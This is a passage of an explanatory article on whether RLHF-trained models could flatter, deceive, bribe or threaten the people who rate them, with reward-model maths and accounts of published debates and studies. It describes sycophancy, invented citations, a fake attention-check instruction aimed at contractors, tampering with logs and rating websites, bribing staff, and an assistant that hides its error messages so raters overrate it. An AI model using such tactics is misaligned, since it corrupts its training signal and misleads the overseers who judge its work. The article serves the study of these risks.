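# Can AI models manipulate or bribe the people who rate them? Labeller incentives and the reward signal in RLHF

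## How human ratings become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Developers use it when they cannot write a formula for a good output, such as a clear explanation or a tactful refusal. Most people can still say which of two attempts they prefer, and RLHF turns many such choices into a numerical reward. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which it announced in 2022, and Anthropic, Meta and NVIDIA have used it for their own models.

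RLHF has a weakness in its design because it rewards good ratings, and doing the task well is only one way to get them. An output might also flatter the rater, mislead them, promise them something or frighten them. Raters, who often work for a wage, also have their own reasons to rate one way or another, whatever the model does.

### From comparisons to scores

The standard recipe goes back to InstructGPT, which OpenAI published in 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook whose web edition was still being revised in September 2026, describes the steps. Developers take a language model that can only continue text and train it on roughly ten thousand examples of questions with good answers. This produces the starting model, which writes competing answers to tens of thousands of prompts. Labellers (people paid to compare or score outputs) pick the better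 answer to each prompt. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, on those choices to predict, as a single number, how well people would like any given answer. Finally, the starting model answers more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the starting model to make high-scoring answers more probable.

A labeller might see the prompt "I have a bad cold. How many days of antibiotics do I need to get over it faster?" with two answers, A and B, and click the one they prefer. Some early projects let labellers mark the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced each mark to a win or loss before fitting the reward model. The winner only has to beat the answer next to it, and both may be wrong.

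To get from wins and losses to scores, developers usually rely on a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which converts any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a three-point lead gives about 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the predictions. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters until the formula gives the labellers' actual choices as high a probability as possible.

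Now suppose A and B explain equally well that antibiotics do nothing for a cold. Over many labellers, each wins half the time, so the fitted gap is zero. If B then adds an opening line praising the question and its share of wins rises to 60% (an invented figure), the gap becomes ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. The data don't show whether the extra wins came from praise or from better medical content, so the praise adds 0.41 points to B's reward, as much as any improvement in content that won 60% of its comparisons.

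Collecting more comparisons does not make this go away. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give the reason: errors that scatter independently around a stable preference average out as the dataset grows, while a shift that pushes many judgements in the same direction survives the averaging. (Their own hypothesis, that stressful working conditions produce such a shift, is untested. The statistical point does not depend on it.)

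### From scores to behaviour

The last stage of training maximises this quantity:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer to it, r(x, y) is the reward model's score, π is the model in training (strictly, the probabilities it gives to each possible answer), and π_ref is the starting model. E is the average over prompts and over the answers that π writes. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π_ref. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as π's answers become unlikely under π_ref. The second term is the KL penalty, and β sets its weight. A larger β keeps the model closer to π_ref, which leaves less room to raise the score.

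*RLBFF* (2025), a paper on training from binary judgements, reports a search over β values of 0.01 and 0.05, in which 0.01 worked better. These values mean little on their own because the effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. If every score is multiplied by ten, a β of 0.01 restrains the model only as much as 0.001 did before.

The objective has an exact solution, and it shows what happens to the 0.41 points. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use it as the base of their analysis (their β is the reciprocal of the one here). At the optimum, each answer's probability is its probability under the starting model, multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled so that everything sums to one. If answers with and without praise are otherwise equal, training multiplies the odds of praise by 1.5^(1/β):

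| β | Praise, if it began in 50% of answers | Praise, if it began in 1% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 2.2% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 37% |

So a behaviour that wins only six comparisons in ten can end up in nearly every answer. Rare behaviour grows slowly at first (right-hand column), and behaviour to which the starting model gives zero probability does not grow. Whether this is enough to keep bribes out of a trained model is disputed.

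The problem is worse than the table suggests, because penalising clumsy attempts at influence does not by itself stop the smoother ones. In the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, the direction of drift under light training depends on the average log-odds across comparisons, so a few heavy losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose the starting model praises the question in ten equally common ways. Nine win 60% of the time against plain answers, and the tenth is so clumsy that labellers pick it 1% of the time. The average log-odds is about −0.09, so on average the reward counts against praise. Yet already at β = 1, praise as a whole becomes more common, because training nearly eliminates the clumsy version and increases the other nine.

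These results assume unlimited comparisons and training that reaches its optimum, and real runs have neither. To test whether the tilt exists in practice, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user voiced a mistaken belief, generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When they sampled several answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, agreement rose with the number of samples on those prompts and fell on the others. This is decent support for the mechanism, although these reward models favoured the correction on most prompts.

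Many developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on the labellers' preference pairs. DPO solves the same optimisation problem, so a bias in the pairs also carries over to the model.

### Sycophancy, deception, bribes and threats

The praise in the example did not change the medical advice. Suppose instead that answer B wrongly tells the user to take antibiotics for seven days. It could still beat a correct answer in several ways.

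It might go along with the user, who assumed that antibiotics work. This is sycophancy, which means telling raters what they want to hear, by agreement or flattery, at the expense of accuracy. The labeller may not be the person who asked. A labeller who shares the misconception may pick B because it matches their view, and one who knows better may still find the correction a little rude. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem is worst where the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, but they did not test this.

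One of the two responses a labeller is comparing might cite a clinical trial that never took place. A labeller with a few minutes per task might believe the citation and choose that response. Deception here means giving the labeller a false belief that raises the rating.

A bribe is a benefit, unrelated to the quality of the work, that is given or promised to the rater in exchange for a high rating. For example, B might end with a gift-card code and the promise of another for whoever selects it. A threat is a statement that the rater, or someone else, will be harmed unless the rating is high. For example, B might include a warning that a vote for the other answer will lead to a fraud report against the labeller's account.

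Unlike sycophancy and deception, bribes and threats work only if the rater notices them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses covertness, the degree to which people are unaware of an attempt to change them, as one of four axes for describing manipulation, along with incentive, intent and harm. It notes that several definitions use covertness to distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion. By that standard, sycophancy and deception are manipulation, while a threat is closer to coercion and a bribe to an ordinary corrupt offer. A gift-card code is also easier to detect than an invented trial, because anyone who reads the transcript can spot the code, while spotting the invented trial takes a literature search.

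None of this requires a model to want anything. Carroll and colleagues define an incentive as existing whenever a behaviour increases the reward in training, and they distinguish it from intent, which would involve something like planning. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes a robotic hand trained to grasp an object, with raters judging its performance from two-dimensional images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked like progress towards a grasp from that angle. This misled the raters and raised the score, though no one has identified a plan behind the behaviour.

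Labellers read answers only while developers are collecting comparisons, which limits all four routes. During the reinforcement learning itself, the reward model scores the answers, and it has no account to lose and can't receive a gift. Offering a bribe raises the score only if the reward model has learned to score such text highly, most obviously because labellers favoured something similar earlier. In the textbook setup, an episode is also just one prompt and one answer, so there is no later turn in which to deliver a promised gift. Neither limit is absolute. Developers often repeat the cycle, with labellers comparing answers from the newly trained model (Meta's Llama 2 went through 14 rounds of data collection, by Lambert's account), and Carroll and colleagues point out that optimising over longer interactions creates more opportunities for manipulation.

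### Bad ratings that no model caused

A rating can be wrong even when no output has influenced the labeller. Labellers get tired, and careful reading takes time. Casper and colleagues observe that employers often pay per example, which rewards cutting corners. In a simple model from *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the labeller with some probability reads a pair carefully and votes their real preference, and otherwise flips a coin. If 30% of votes are coin flips, a true 60% preference shows up as 57%, and the reward gap shrinks from 0.41 to 0.28. This kind of carelessness doesn't favour any type of answer, so it weakens the credit for good medical advice as well as for flattery.

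Other misreporting pushes the ratings in a particular direction. Liu and colleagues describe work by Hao and Duan in which labellers skew their reports to pull the aggregate towards their own interests. Casper and colleagues raise the possibility that a saboteur could plant a hidden trigger in the finished model by preferring harmful answers whenever a certain phrase appears, though in 2023 they considered it unclear how feasible such an attack was. In all these cases the remedy is for the employer to change how it pays, checks and hires labellers, since making the model more honest would not stop them misreporting.

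A model might also tamper with the recorded score without influencing the rater. An AI agent that can run code on a company's machines might overwrite the file that stores the ratings or edit the program that computes the reward. Training would then not use the labeller's honest rating. A chatbot that only returns text has no such access. Tampering requires a different kind of defence, because better labellers and better pay don't stop a model that has permission to edit the log.

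### Who rates, and how much it still matters

Raters include paid labellers and chatbot users. Paid labellers follow long written instructions and usually work through a data vendor. Users may click a thumbs-up button or choose between two replies, with no instructions or pay. They are also asking about their own lives, so any agreement or flattery is directed at them, while a labeller mostly reads replies that flatter someone else. According to Lambert, whether users' clicks train future models or only help compare existing ones varies by application.

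The remaining kind of rater is an AI grader, a model that rates another model's outputs in place of a person. It can't be bribed with money, but it has its own biases, such as a preference for answers it wrote itself. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human ratings are high in noise and low in bias, while AI ratings are low in noise and high in bias. That would favour human raters, because noise averages out in training while bias grows. But low bias in human ratings is hard to reconcile with his own list of flaws that pass from those ratings into models, which includes sycophancy and a preference for long answers.

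However, Lambert estimates that one human comparison in 2026 costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while an AI grader's costs less than a cent. Other methods have also reduced the share of training that needs a human opinion. For mathematics and code, developers increasingly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer or runs the tests. Where no such check exists, they may give an AI grader a rubric, which is a list of criteria for that prompt. A human expert can write the rubric, but in the recipes Lambert reproduces, a language model drafts it. Human-preference training was once the main part of the process and is now one of several.

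Training on human preferences has not disappeared. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model trained mainly on checkable problems, went through a final stage that combined those problems with reward models for general preferences. NVIDIA has combined purchased human comparisons with AI feedback. Lambert writes that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that a modest contract for it costs about $500,000. He built open models at Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, so he knows the field but views the closed laboratories from outside. He says the balance between human and AI ratings in the latest models is unknown. He adds that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

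## The argument over threats and bribes to labellers

In 2015 Paul Christiano, who later helped to develop RLHF, imagined a system that labels videos. One video shows only the words "I'll give you $100 if you classify this as an apple". If the system has learned to predict which label a person would choose, it may answer "apple", because some people would take the $100.

Christiano's essay, *Two Kinds of Generalization*, contrasts this system with one that connects videos to descriptions in roughly the way a human brain does. Both give the same labels to ordinary videos of fruit, so a developer who tests only ordinary videos can't tell which one they have. The systems give different labels to videos that bribe, threaten or otherwise exploit the person. Such videos are rare, but a powerful enough search for whatever most reliably gets the label "apple" would find them. RLHF combines a similar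 predictor, the reward model, with a similar search.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a more general argument in item 20 of *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He argues that human raters make regular, easily described errors, so the best predictor of their ratings must predict those errors too. It will then correctly give higher scores to outputs that cause them. He concludes that an AI that perfectly learned and perfectly maximised the ratings would kill the raters.

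Raters plainly make regular errors, but the conclusion also assumes a training process that learns and maximises perfectly, which no real process does. Much of the later argument is about how far an imperfect process moves toward the same result.

### Cruder ways to reach the reward

Ajeya Cotra worked through some specific possibilities in 2022, in the *Appendices* to an essay on how ordinary training methods could lead to an AI takeover. The essay follows a highly capable model called Alex, which a fictional company, Magma, trains on human feedback and automated rewards. Cotra suggests that Alex could raise its reward by:

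- editing the log of its own actions before the evaluators read it, for example to correct a prediction that turned out to be wrong
- writing output that looks like a routine instruction to the contractors, telling them to enter a thumbs-up as part of an attention check (a test that a worker is still reading)
- changing the rating website so that a click on thumbs-down records a thumbs-up
- bribing a Magma employee to alter the reward, by feeding them ideas that would get them promoted or by helping them embezzle money.

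Only the offer to the employee is a bribe, and that employee need not be a labeller. The fake attention check is deception, because contractors who obey it believe they are following their employer's rules. Editing the log or the website is tampering.

Cotra considers all of these more speculative than softer ways of exploiting evaluators' biases. People would see them as blatant violations, and if they discovered one, they might give the model a large negative reward after the fact or start a bigger retraining project. They may not recognise softer manipulation as bad even when they see it. Opportunities for fraud may also be rare if Magma's security is good, and manipulating evaluators in more ordinary ways may take less computation or time.

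If Alex cared only about immediate reward, it might take the opportunity despite the risk of being discovered later. Cotra adds that after a single attempt, training would immediately strengthen whatever inclination led Alex to try, and a later penalty might not fully reverse this. Developers could set traps, such as an apparent chance to hack the rating website, and penalise Alex for falling into them. She expects traps to make fraud and hacking less likely, since Alex couldn't always tell a trap from a real opportunity, but she doubts they would remove the motive.

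The model with this foresight is hypothetical. Cotra wrote in 2022 that the models of the day lacked the creativity and situational awareness to behave like Alex. A model without foresight faces a more direct deterrent, because a labeller who recognises a bribe can vote for the other answer.

### Why GPT-4 did not bribe anyone

By 2024 a model could at least describe the strategy. That year Zack M. Davis published *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue between Simplicia, who is optimistic about current training methods, and Doomimir, who expects them to end in disaster. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, then wrote replies for Doomimir in the comments, and Davis answered as Simplicia. Wentworth warned that he was writing in character and would not necessarily say all of it himself, "especially the harsh parts".

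In Davis's original text, Doomimir begins the argument by claiming that people who press a thumbs-up button will make mistakes. In this view, training therefore pushes a model towards "playing the training game", which means modelling the process that gives out reward instead of adopting the goals its developers intended. Simplicia finds this plausible as philosophy but asks whether real networks behave that way.

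Wentworth's Doomimir answers that Christiano's bribe is not hard to discover. People see at once that a $100 offer might change a label, and a machine learning system that couldn't work this out would be far behind them in a very practical area. He also cites the robotic hand that only seemed to grasp its object, and says he has heard from people who work with RLHF that larger models exploit raters' mistakes more. Simplicia asks for details. These reports would matter a great deal if they held up, but a secondhand general impression is weak evidence.

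She accepts that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could suggest bribery. When asked how to get good ratings, it listed "Offering Incentives for Mislabeling" seventh among eight strategies. But she denies that this shows a motive. GPT-4 can explain bribery because people on the internet have explained it, much as it can explain arson. The robotic hand learned everything from reinforcement, whereas a language model gets most of its abilities from predicting text and is then adjusted comparatively little.

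This leaves both of them with the question of why GPT-4 did not threaten or bribe labellers, if it could conceive of doing so and its training rewarded high ratings.

Simplicia answers that the algorithms used in RLHF make a model's behaviour more like whatever earned reward in the past, rather than making it survey every possible action and choose the one with the highest expected reward. She compares this to her own avoidance of heroin. Taking it would reinforce taking it again, but she has never started and does not want to become an addict. Likewise, a model that has never offered a bribe has never been rewarded for one. She also argues that the KL penalty discourages threats and bribes because they would be a large departure from the starting model.

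Wentworth's Doomimir argues instead that models don't threaten or bribe labellers because, at current levels of capability, threats and bribes are poor ways to get high ratings. Labellers know that the model is unlikely to hurt or pay them.

On Wentworth's account, later models should bribe labellers more often once bribes start to work, while on Simplicia's, an effective bribe could still go unused if training never happened to produce and reward one. GPT-4's failure to bribe anyone can't settle the dispute because it fits both accounts.

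It also falls short of the evidence Cotra had asked for. She wanted many cases in which researchers showed that a model had some ability, described training that seemed to reward using it, and correctly predicted that the model would do some other specific thing instead. GPT-4 had such an ability, but nobody had established that using it would have raised the reward.

Wentworth also says that threats and bribes are only stand-ins for less visible methods that work better on raters. A model might repeat a falsehood that most raters believe, even if expert papers in its training data contradict it. It might give detailed citations because raters like them and don't have time to look them up. It might recommend a product that works well now and does great harm decades later, as leaded petrol did. In each case a rater could approve the answer in good faith.

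His Doomimir anticipates the complaint that the supposed failures are suspiciously hard to see. He replies that this is central to the threat model, because developers fix only the failures they notice. This is a reasonable account of which failures would survive, but it also means that an absence of visible failures is uninformative. To test the claim, researchers need a better way of judging answers than the ratings used in training.

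### What a labeller stands to gain

Wentworth supports the claim that tricks work better than threats with a memory of a Boy Scouts leadership workshop. People paired off, and one partner tried to talk the other into opening a closed fist. He recalls that only two people succeeded. One handed over a dollar, and Wentworth tricked his partner into thinking the exercise had finished. Others tried threats and empty promises, without success.

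This is one anecdote from memory, about scouts with little at stake who had specific instructions to resist. It says little about a contractor working alone through hundreds of comparisons. It also doesn't count against bribery in general, since one of the two successes was a bribe with actual money. (Later experiments have measured how far payment and persuasion move human judges.)

The underlying point can be written as a choice. A labeller who cares about money and conscience accepts a bribe if

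q·B > d·L + m

Here q is the chance that the promise is kept, B is the size of the bribe, d is the chance that the employer detects the false rating, L is the labeller's loss if caught, and m is the moral cost of rating dishonestly, expressed in money. The left side is the labeller's expected gain, and the right side is their expected loss.

Suppose a chatbot promises a labeller $1,000, and the labeller thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of being paid. The job is worth $2,000 to the labeller, the chance of detection is 5%, and the labeller has no moral objection. These figures are illustrative, as are those in the last row of the table.

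| Offer | Expected gain, q·B | Expected loss, d·L + m |
|---|---|---|
| A promise that is almost certainly empty | 0.001 × $1,000 = $1 | 0.05 × $2,000 = $100 |
| Payment on the spot | 1 × $1,000 = $1,000 | 0.05 × $2,000 = $100 |
| An empty promise, when the two answers are equally good | 0.001 × $1,000 = $1 | 0.0001 × $2,000 = $0.20 |

The first two rows support Wentworth's argument. With the other numbers fixed, the labeller accepts only if they think the promise has more than a 10% chance of being kept, and few people would trust a chatbot that much.

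In the last row, the two answers are equally good, so neither vote looks wrong to an auditor or is dishonest, and both d and m are close to zero. Even an almost worthless promise might then break the tie. But this assumes the labeller treats the bribing answer as otherwise equal. Many would vote against it because the offer is strange and improper, or report it, and the inequality leaves out any reward for reporting.

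A bribe paid "on the spot" is enforceable only if the money depends on the vote. If an answer just contains something useful, such as a gift-card code, the labeller can copy it and choose the other answer, so the gift works only through gratitude. To enforce a bribe, the model needs a way to learn how the labeller voted and pay accordingly, which a single-reply chatbot lacks. In Cotra's scenario, by contrast, Alex keeps working at the company and can stop supplying good ideas if the bribed employee stops helping, so both sides have a reason to keep the bargain.

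For a threat, B is the harm that the labeller avoids by giving in, and q is the chance that the vote decides whether the labeller suffers it. An empty threat fails for the same reason as an empty promise. A model could raise q by falsely claiming, for instance, that it can suspend the labeller's account, but the threat would then depend on deception.

Deception alone avoids most of this calculation. Labellers who believe an invented citation think they are rating honestly, so they don't worry about being caught or feel guilty. The fake attention check also gives them a reason to comply, because they think obeying it protects their pay. This is a better argument for Wentworth's conclusion than the closed fists, but it covers only what labellers would do after reading such an answer, and training has to produce that answer first.

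### Whether the KL penalty keeps bribes out

Simplicia's remark that bribes would have a large KL divergence sounds precise, but she attaches no number to it. Wentworth's Doomimir complains that none of her argument follows from an actual bound on the divergence. The exact solution to the RLHF objective makes it possible to check:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Here π₀ is the starting model, π* is the model after ideal training, r and β are still the reward and the weight of the KL penalty, and ∝ means "proportional to".

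Suppose bribing text has a probability of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) under the starting model and scores one point more than every other answer. With that lead, it would win about 73% of comparisons. The middle column below gives the weight of the bribing text relative to all the other answers combined.

| β | Relative weight, 10⁻⁹ × e^(1/β) | Share of answers with a bribe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 2 × 10⁻⁵ | about 0.002% |
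| 0.05 | about 0.5 | about 33% |
| 0.04 | about 72 | about 99% |

With a modest reduction in β, the model goes from almost never producing the bribe to almost always producing it. Switching entirely to text with a probability of 10⁻⁹ gives a KL divergence of ln(10⁹) ≈ 20.7. At β = 0.1, the penalty is about 2.1 points, more than the 1 point of reward the bribe adds. At β = 0.04, the penalty is about 0.8 points, less than the added reward. The two are equal at β = 1/20.7 ≈ 0.048.

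So the KL penalty is not guaranteed to prevent bribes. Whether it does depends on how rare they are, how much reward they receive and how heavily the developer penalises change.

Simplicia has a stronger argument, based on how training works. The formula describes an optimum, but the algorithm can reinforce only the answers that the model writes. If a run draws ten million answers (an illustrative figure) and one in a billion contains a bribe, the expected number of bribes is 0.01. About 99% of such runs would therefore contain no bribe to reinforce, however much the optimum favoured bribery.

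A later comment in the thread, also in Doomimir's voice, disputes the assumption of rarity. Web text contains a lot of reasoning about threats and promises, so a model trained to predict it should not assign them near-zero probability. The KL divergence also does not become very large when the trained model does something fairly common more often, so staying close to web text by this measure does not guarantee safety.

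The result depends heavily on how often the model's answers contain bribes to begin with. If one answer in 100,000 did, ten million answers would include about 100 bribes, which training could reinforce. With the same one-point advantage and β = 0.1, the share of answers containing a bribe at the optimum would be about 18% instead of 0.002%.

Neither figure for the starting frequency is a measurement, and one commenter fairly objected that the claim about pretraining making exploitation easier means little without numbers. Threats can still be rare in replies to questions about antibiotics even though they are common in crime fiction and angry emails. In the standard recipe, the starting model has also already trained on thousands of good answers, which should make threats rarer still. On the other side, another commenter pointed out that Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, had already threatened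 a journalist. That shows a chatbot can produce threats without being asked for crime fiction, but not that training had rewarded threats as a way to get ratings.

Davis relies more on experiment than on the formula. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise text under KL penalties of different strengths. As they weakened the penalty, the reward model's scores kept rising, but people's preference for the summaries rose at first and then fell. The most heavily optimised summaries contained tripled question marks and the phrase "pls halp". This supports Simplicia's view that a little optimisation can help while a lot does harm, although the harm in this case was gibberish rather than extortion.

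Wentworth objects that the researchers judged the final summaries by asking people which they preferred. That test can catch summaries that only the reward model overrates, but not the failures he expects, which are summaries that mislead people too.

### Why one susceptible labeller is not enough

The KL calculation was generous to bribery, since it assumed that bribing text wins 73% of its comparisons. A reward model learns from many labellers, and some of them would be offended. Suppose a bribe wins over 2% of labellers and repels the other 98%, who choose the competing answer. The fitted reward gap is

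ln(0.02/0.98) ≈ −3.9

The bribe lowers the answer's reward by almost four points. Even at β = 1, training would divide the odds of bribing by 49, and a lighter KL penalty would reduce them further. Raising the offer helps only if it changes more votes. A labeller who would do anything for $1,000 still has one vote per comparison, the same as a labeller with a slight preference.

By contrast, praise for the question won 60% of comparisons in the earlier example and earned +0.41. It could have done this by tipping a modest number of close decisions, without overwhelming anyone's judgement. Pooled ratings therefore favour influence that works slightly on many people over influence that works powerfully on a few. Labellers on average may like flattery and dislike bribes, which would explain more simply than either character does why RLHF produces sycophancy more readily than bribes.

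The protection disappears if the model can identify susceptible labellers from their prompts. The reward r(x, y) depends on the prompt x as well as the answer y. If a certain kind of prompt comes only from the susceptible 2%, and the same people rate the replies, a bribe can score well on those prompts without lowering the reward on others. The model could learn to bribe those labellers and behave normally with everyone else.

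A model would need a strong clue to pick out the susceptible labellers. If susceptible labellers always accept a bribe and the others always refuse, offering one gains reward only when the labeller is more likely than not to be susceptible. With 2% of labellers susceptible, the initial odds are 1 to 49, so the clue in the prompt must be more than 49 times as common among susceptible labellers as among the rest. A stored profile or a long personal conversation might be that informative, but a labeller's spelling or choice of topic is unlikely to be. Experimenters have since trained models on simulated users, only a few of whom are susceptible.

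Labellers often rate replies to prompts that somebody else wrote, which makes such targeting harder. Cotra does not expect variety among raters to solve the problem with a model as capable as Alex, which might guess the knowledge, politics and biases of its likely raters. She also points out that some tactics, such as flattery, work on almost everyone, so the model wouldn't need to guess.

### Whether models learn the raters' mistakes

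If bribes are only stand-ins, the main question is whether a model trained on flawed ratings learns the flaws. Simplicia was originally optimistic because of an experiment with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. Researchers could add twenty noisy labels for every correct one and still train a network that read the digits well. The correct label only had to be slightly more common than the most common wrong one.

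If twenty random labels are spread evenly over ten digits, each digit gets two. Adding the one correct label gives the right digit three, more than any other. The network can therefore learn that the answer is the most frequent digit, even though most individual labels are wrong.

Wentworth replies that Yudkowsky's argument concerns cases where raters' most common answer is wrong. He examines an experiment that biased the noise towards one confusing label. By his reading, accuracy stayed near 90% even when the correct label was only slightly more common, and fell to about 50% when the two were equally common. He predicts that the network would mostly give the wrong answer once the wrong label became the more common one. A critic in the thread answers that heavy mislabelling that falls short of a majority is also a regular error, and that the network stayed surprisingly accurate despite it.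 Another commenter observes that accuracy fell earlier than Wentworth's explanation implied, though he thinks the experiment has little relevance either way.

A predictor can learn errors that follow a pattern, as an example with two decks of cards shows (another commenter used a slightly different version). One deck should contain only zeros and the other only ones. If somebody swaps a third of the cards at random, the best prediction for the first deck is still zero every time, which would be right for the original deck. If they instead swap exactly every third card, a good predictor learns the pattern and gives the wrong answer every third time, even though the number of errors in the deck is the same.

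This gives models that predict raters an advantage over models that just tell the truth, because they can tell the truth when raters reward it and a falsehood when raters prefer one. Sceptics answer that training doesn't necessarily find a strategy just because it has an advantage. People do not usually end up pursuing the activation of their own reward circuits, and they only learned that these circuits exist from neuroscience. Inferring the hidden source of a training signal may be similarly difficult for a neural network.

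Wentworth wanted an experiment with a better standard of correctness than the training labels, and he thought OpenAI had provided one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues had a weak model supervise a stronger one, as an analogy for people supervising a more capable AI. They trained the strong model on the weak model's labels, some of them wrong, and compared its answers with the truth. According to the accompanying announcement of the same name, the strong model might imitate the weak model's errors, since it was trained to reproduce that model's labels. Or it might already know how to do the task, so that even flawed labels would be enough to draw out the knowledge.

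Wentworth made a rough estimate from the charts for the language tasks. The weak model was right about 60% of the time, and the strong model disagreed with it in about 10% of those cases, which gives 10% × 60% = 6 percentage points of error that the strong model made on its own. The weak model was wrong the other 40% of the time, and the strong model agreed with it in about 70% of those cases, which gives 70% × 40% = 28 points. The strong model was therefore wrong 34% of the time, and Wentworth attributed 28 of those 34 points to learning the weak model's errors.

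The reply is that two models can make the same mistake without one having learned it from the other, because some questions are hard and related models have similar weaknesses. Attributing all 28 points to the flawed labels assumes that the strong model would otherwise have answered all of those questions correctly. The right comparison is with the same strong model trained on correct labels.

A measure from the original research makes this comparison. EleutherAI, a research group that has run its own weak-to-strong experiments, explains it as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

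PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

*Student* is the performance of the strong model trained on weak labels, *weak* is its supervisor's performance, and *ceiling* is the strong model's performance when trained on correct labels. PGR is 0 if the student does no better than its supervisor, as would happen if it imitated the supervisor perfectly, and 1 if it does as well as the strong model trained on correct labels.

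On Wentworth's figures, the supervisor scores 60% and the student 66%. His estimate doesn't include the ceiling, so the table tries three possible values.

| Assumed ceiling | PGR | Points of error due to the weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 0.18 | 28 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 24 |
| 75% | 0.40 | 9 |

His figure of 28 points holds only if the ceiling is 94%. If the ceiling were 75%, most of the student's errors would have happened anyway. The estimate therefore doesn't establish that imitation was the main problem, though it would have been if the ceiling were high.

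Wentworth's critics also pointed out that the strong model agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less often as its computing power grew relative to the supervisor's. This counts against the claim that more capable models always copy flawed supervision more faithfully. But one reply cited a result in the paper's appendix as a serious reason for caution. The strong model copied the supervisor's errors heavily when they were easy to predict. Yudkowsky's argument is about regular, predictable errors, so this is arguably the more relevant case.

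The concern remains in more recent work. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports that strong models still overfit significantly to wrong labels from weak supervisors, and attributes this to the strong models' ability to fit training data closely. It also warns that filtering out the wrong labels can leave a poorer set of questions, which makes the strong model worse at hard ones.

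Stopping training early may help, because a model might learn the task before it learns the errors. One commenter expected this to keep performance from getting worse on most tasks, but also expected performance to stop improving quite soon. He thought studies of models optimised against a reward model were a closer comparison to RLHF than the weak-to-strong experiments, in which the strong model only learns to match labels on questions that somebody else chose. In RLHF, the model writes the answers itself, so training can steer it towards answers that raters are most likely to misjudge.

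## Mathematical models of a rater who can be deceived

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies partial observability, where a rater sees only part of what happened and guesses the rest. In its example, an AI assistant installs software on a computer, and the rater judges the work from the log without seeing the computer. ChatGPT's users were already in this position when it began to browse the web, since they clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down without seeing the pages it had read.

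### A program that hides its error messages

The assistant installs a graphics driver, which always works. It can then stop, try to install CUDA (NVIDIA's software for running calculations on graphics chips) with ordinary logging, or try to install it with an added instruction that discards error messages. Either attempt succeeds half the time. To the rater, the driver is worth 1 point and CUDA another 10. A failed attempt loses 5 points, or 6 if the assistant hides the failure.

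A successful installation leaves the same message in the log whether or not the assistant discards errors. But a hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after the driver. Suppose a rater who sees this log thinks the two explanations are equally likely. Stopping is worth 1 and a hidden failure is worth 1 − 6 = −5, so the rater values the log at the average, −2. A failure with a visible error message is worth 1 − 5 = −4. The rater therefore prefers the log without an error message to the log with one, even though a hidden failure is the worst outcome.

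| What the assistant does after the driver | True reward | Apparent reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | ½ · 11 + ½ · (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | ½ · 11 + ½ · (−5) = 3 | ½ · 11 + ½ · (−2) = 4.5 |

RLHF trains the assistant on the rater's votes, so it selects the behaviour with the highest apparent reward, and the assistant hides its errors. Lang and colleagues got this result when they ran the example with a simulated rater.

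A more suspicious rater would prevent it. If the rater thinks a silent log hides a failure with probability s, the silent log is worth 1 − 6s. Honest logging, worth −4, scores higher only when s exceeds 5/6, or about 83%.

A rater's suspicion can also make the assistant do worse work. Suppose CUDA installs only 10% of the time and the rater is 90% sure that silence hides a failure. Stopping is now the best choice, with a true reward of 1, but to the rater it appears to be worth 1 − 6 · 0.9 = −4.4. Trying CUDA with open logging has a true and apparent reward of −2.5, while hiding errors appears to be worth about −2.9. RLHF therefore selects the open attempt, which will probably fail and whose main advantage is showing that the assistant isn't hiding anything.

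No fixed level of suspicion on the rater's part would lead RLHF to the right choice here. Hiding errors always looks better than stopping, because a hidden failure produces the same log as stopping and a success produces a better one.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define these two failures by comparing how good a course of events is with how good it looks to the rater. The overestimation error is the apparent reward minus the true reward, or zero if that difference is negative. The underestimation error is the true reward minus the apparent reward, or zero if that difference is negative. They average each error over the courses of events that a policy (a rule for choosing actions) can produce, then compare the averages with those of a reference policy, usually the one with the highest true reward.

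- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher average overestimation error than the reference policy and a higher apparent reward.
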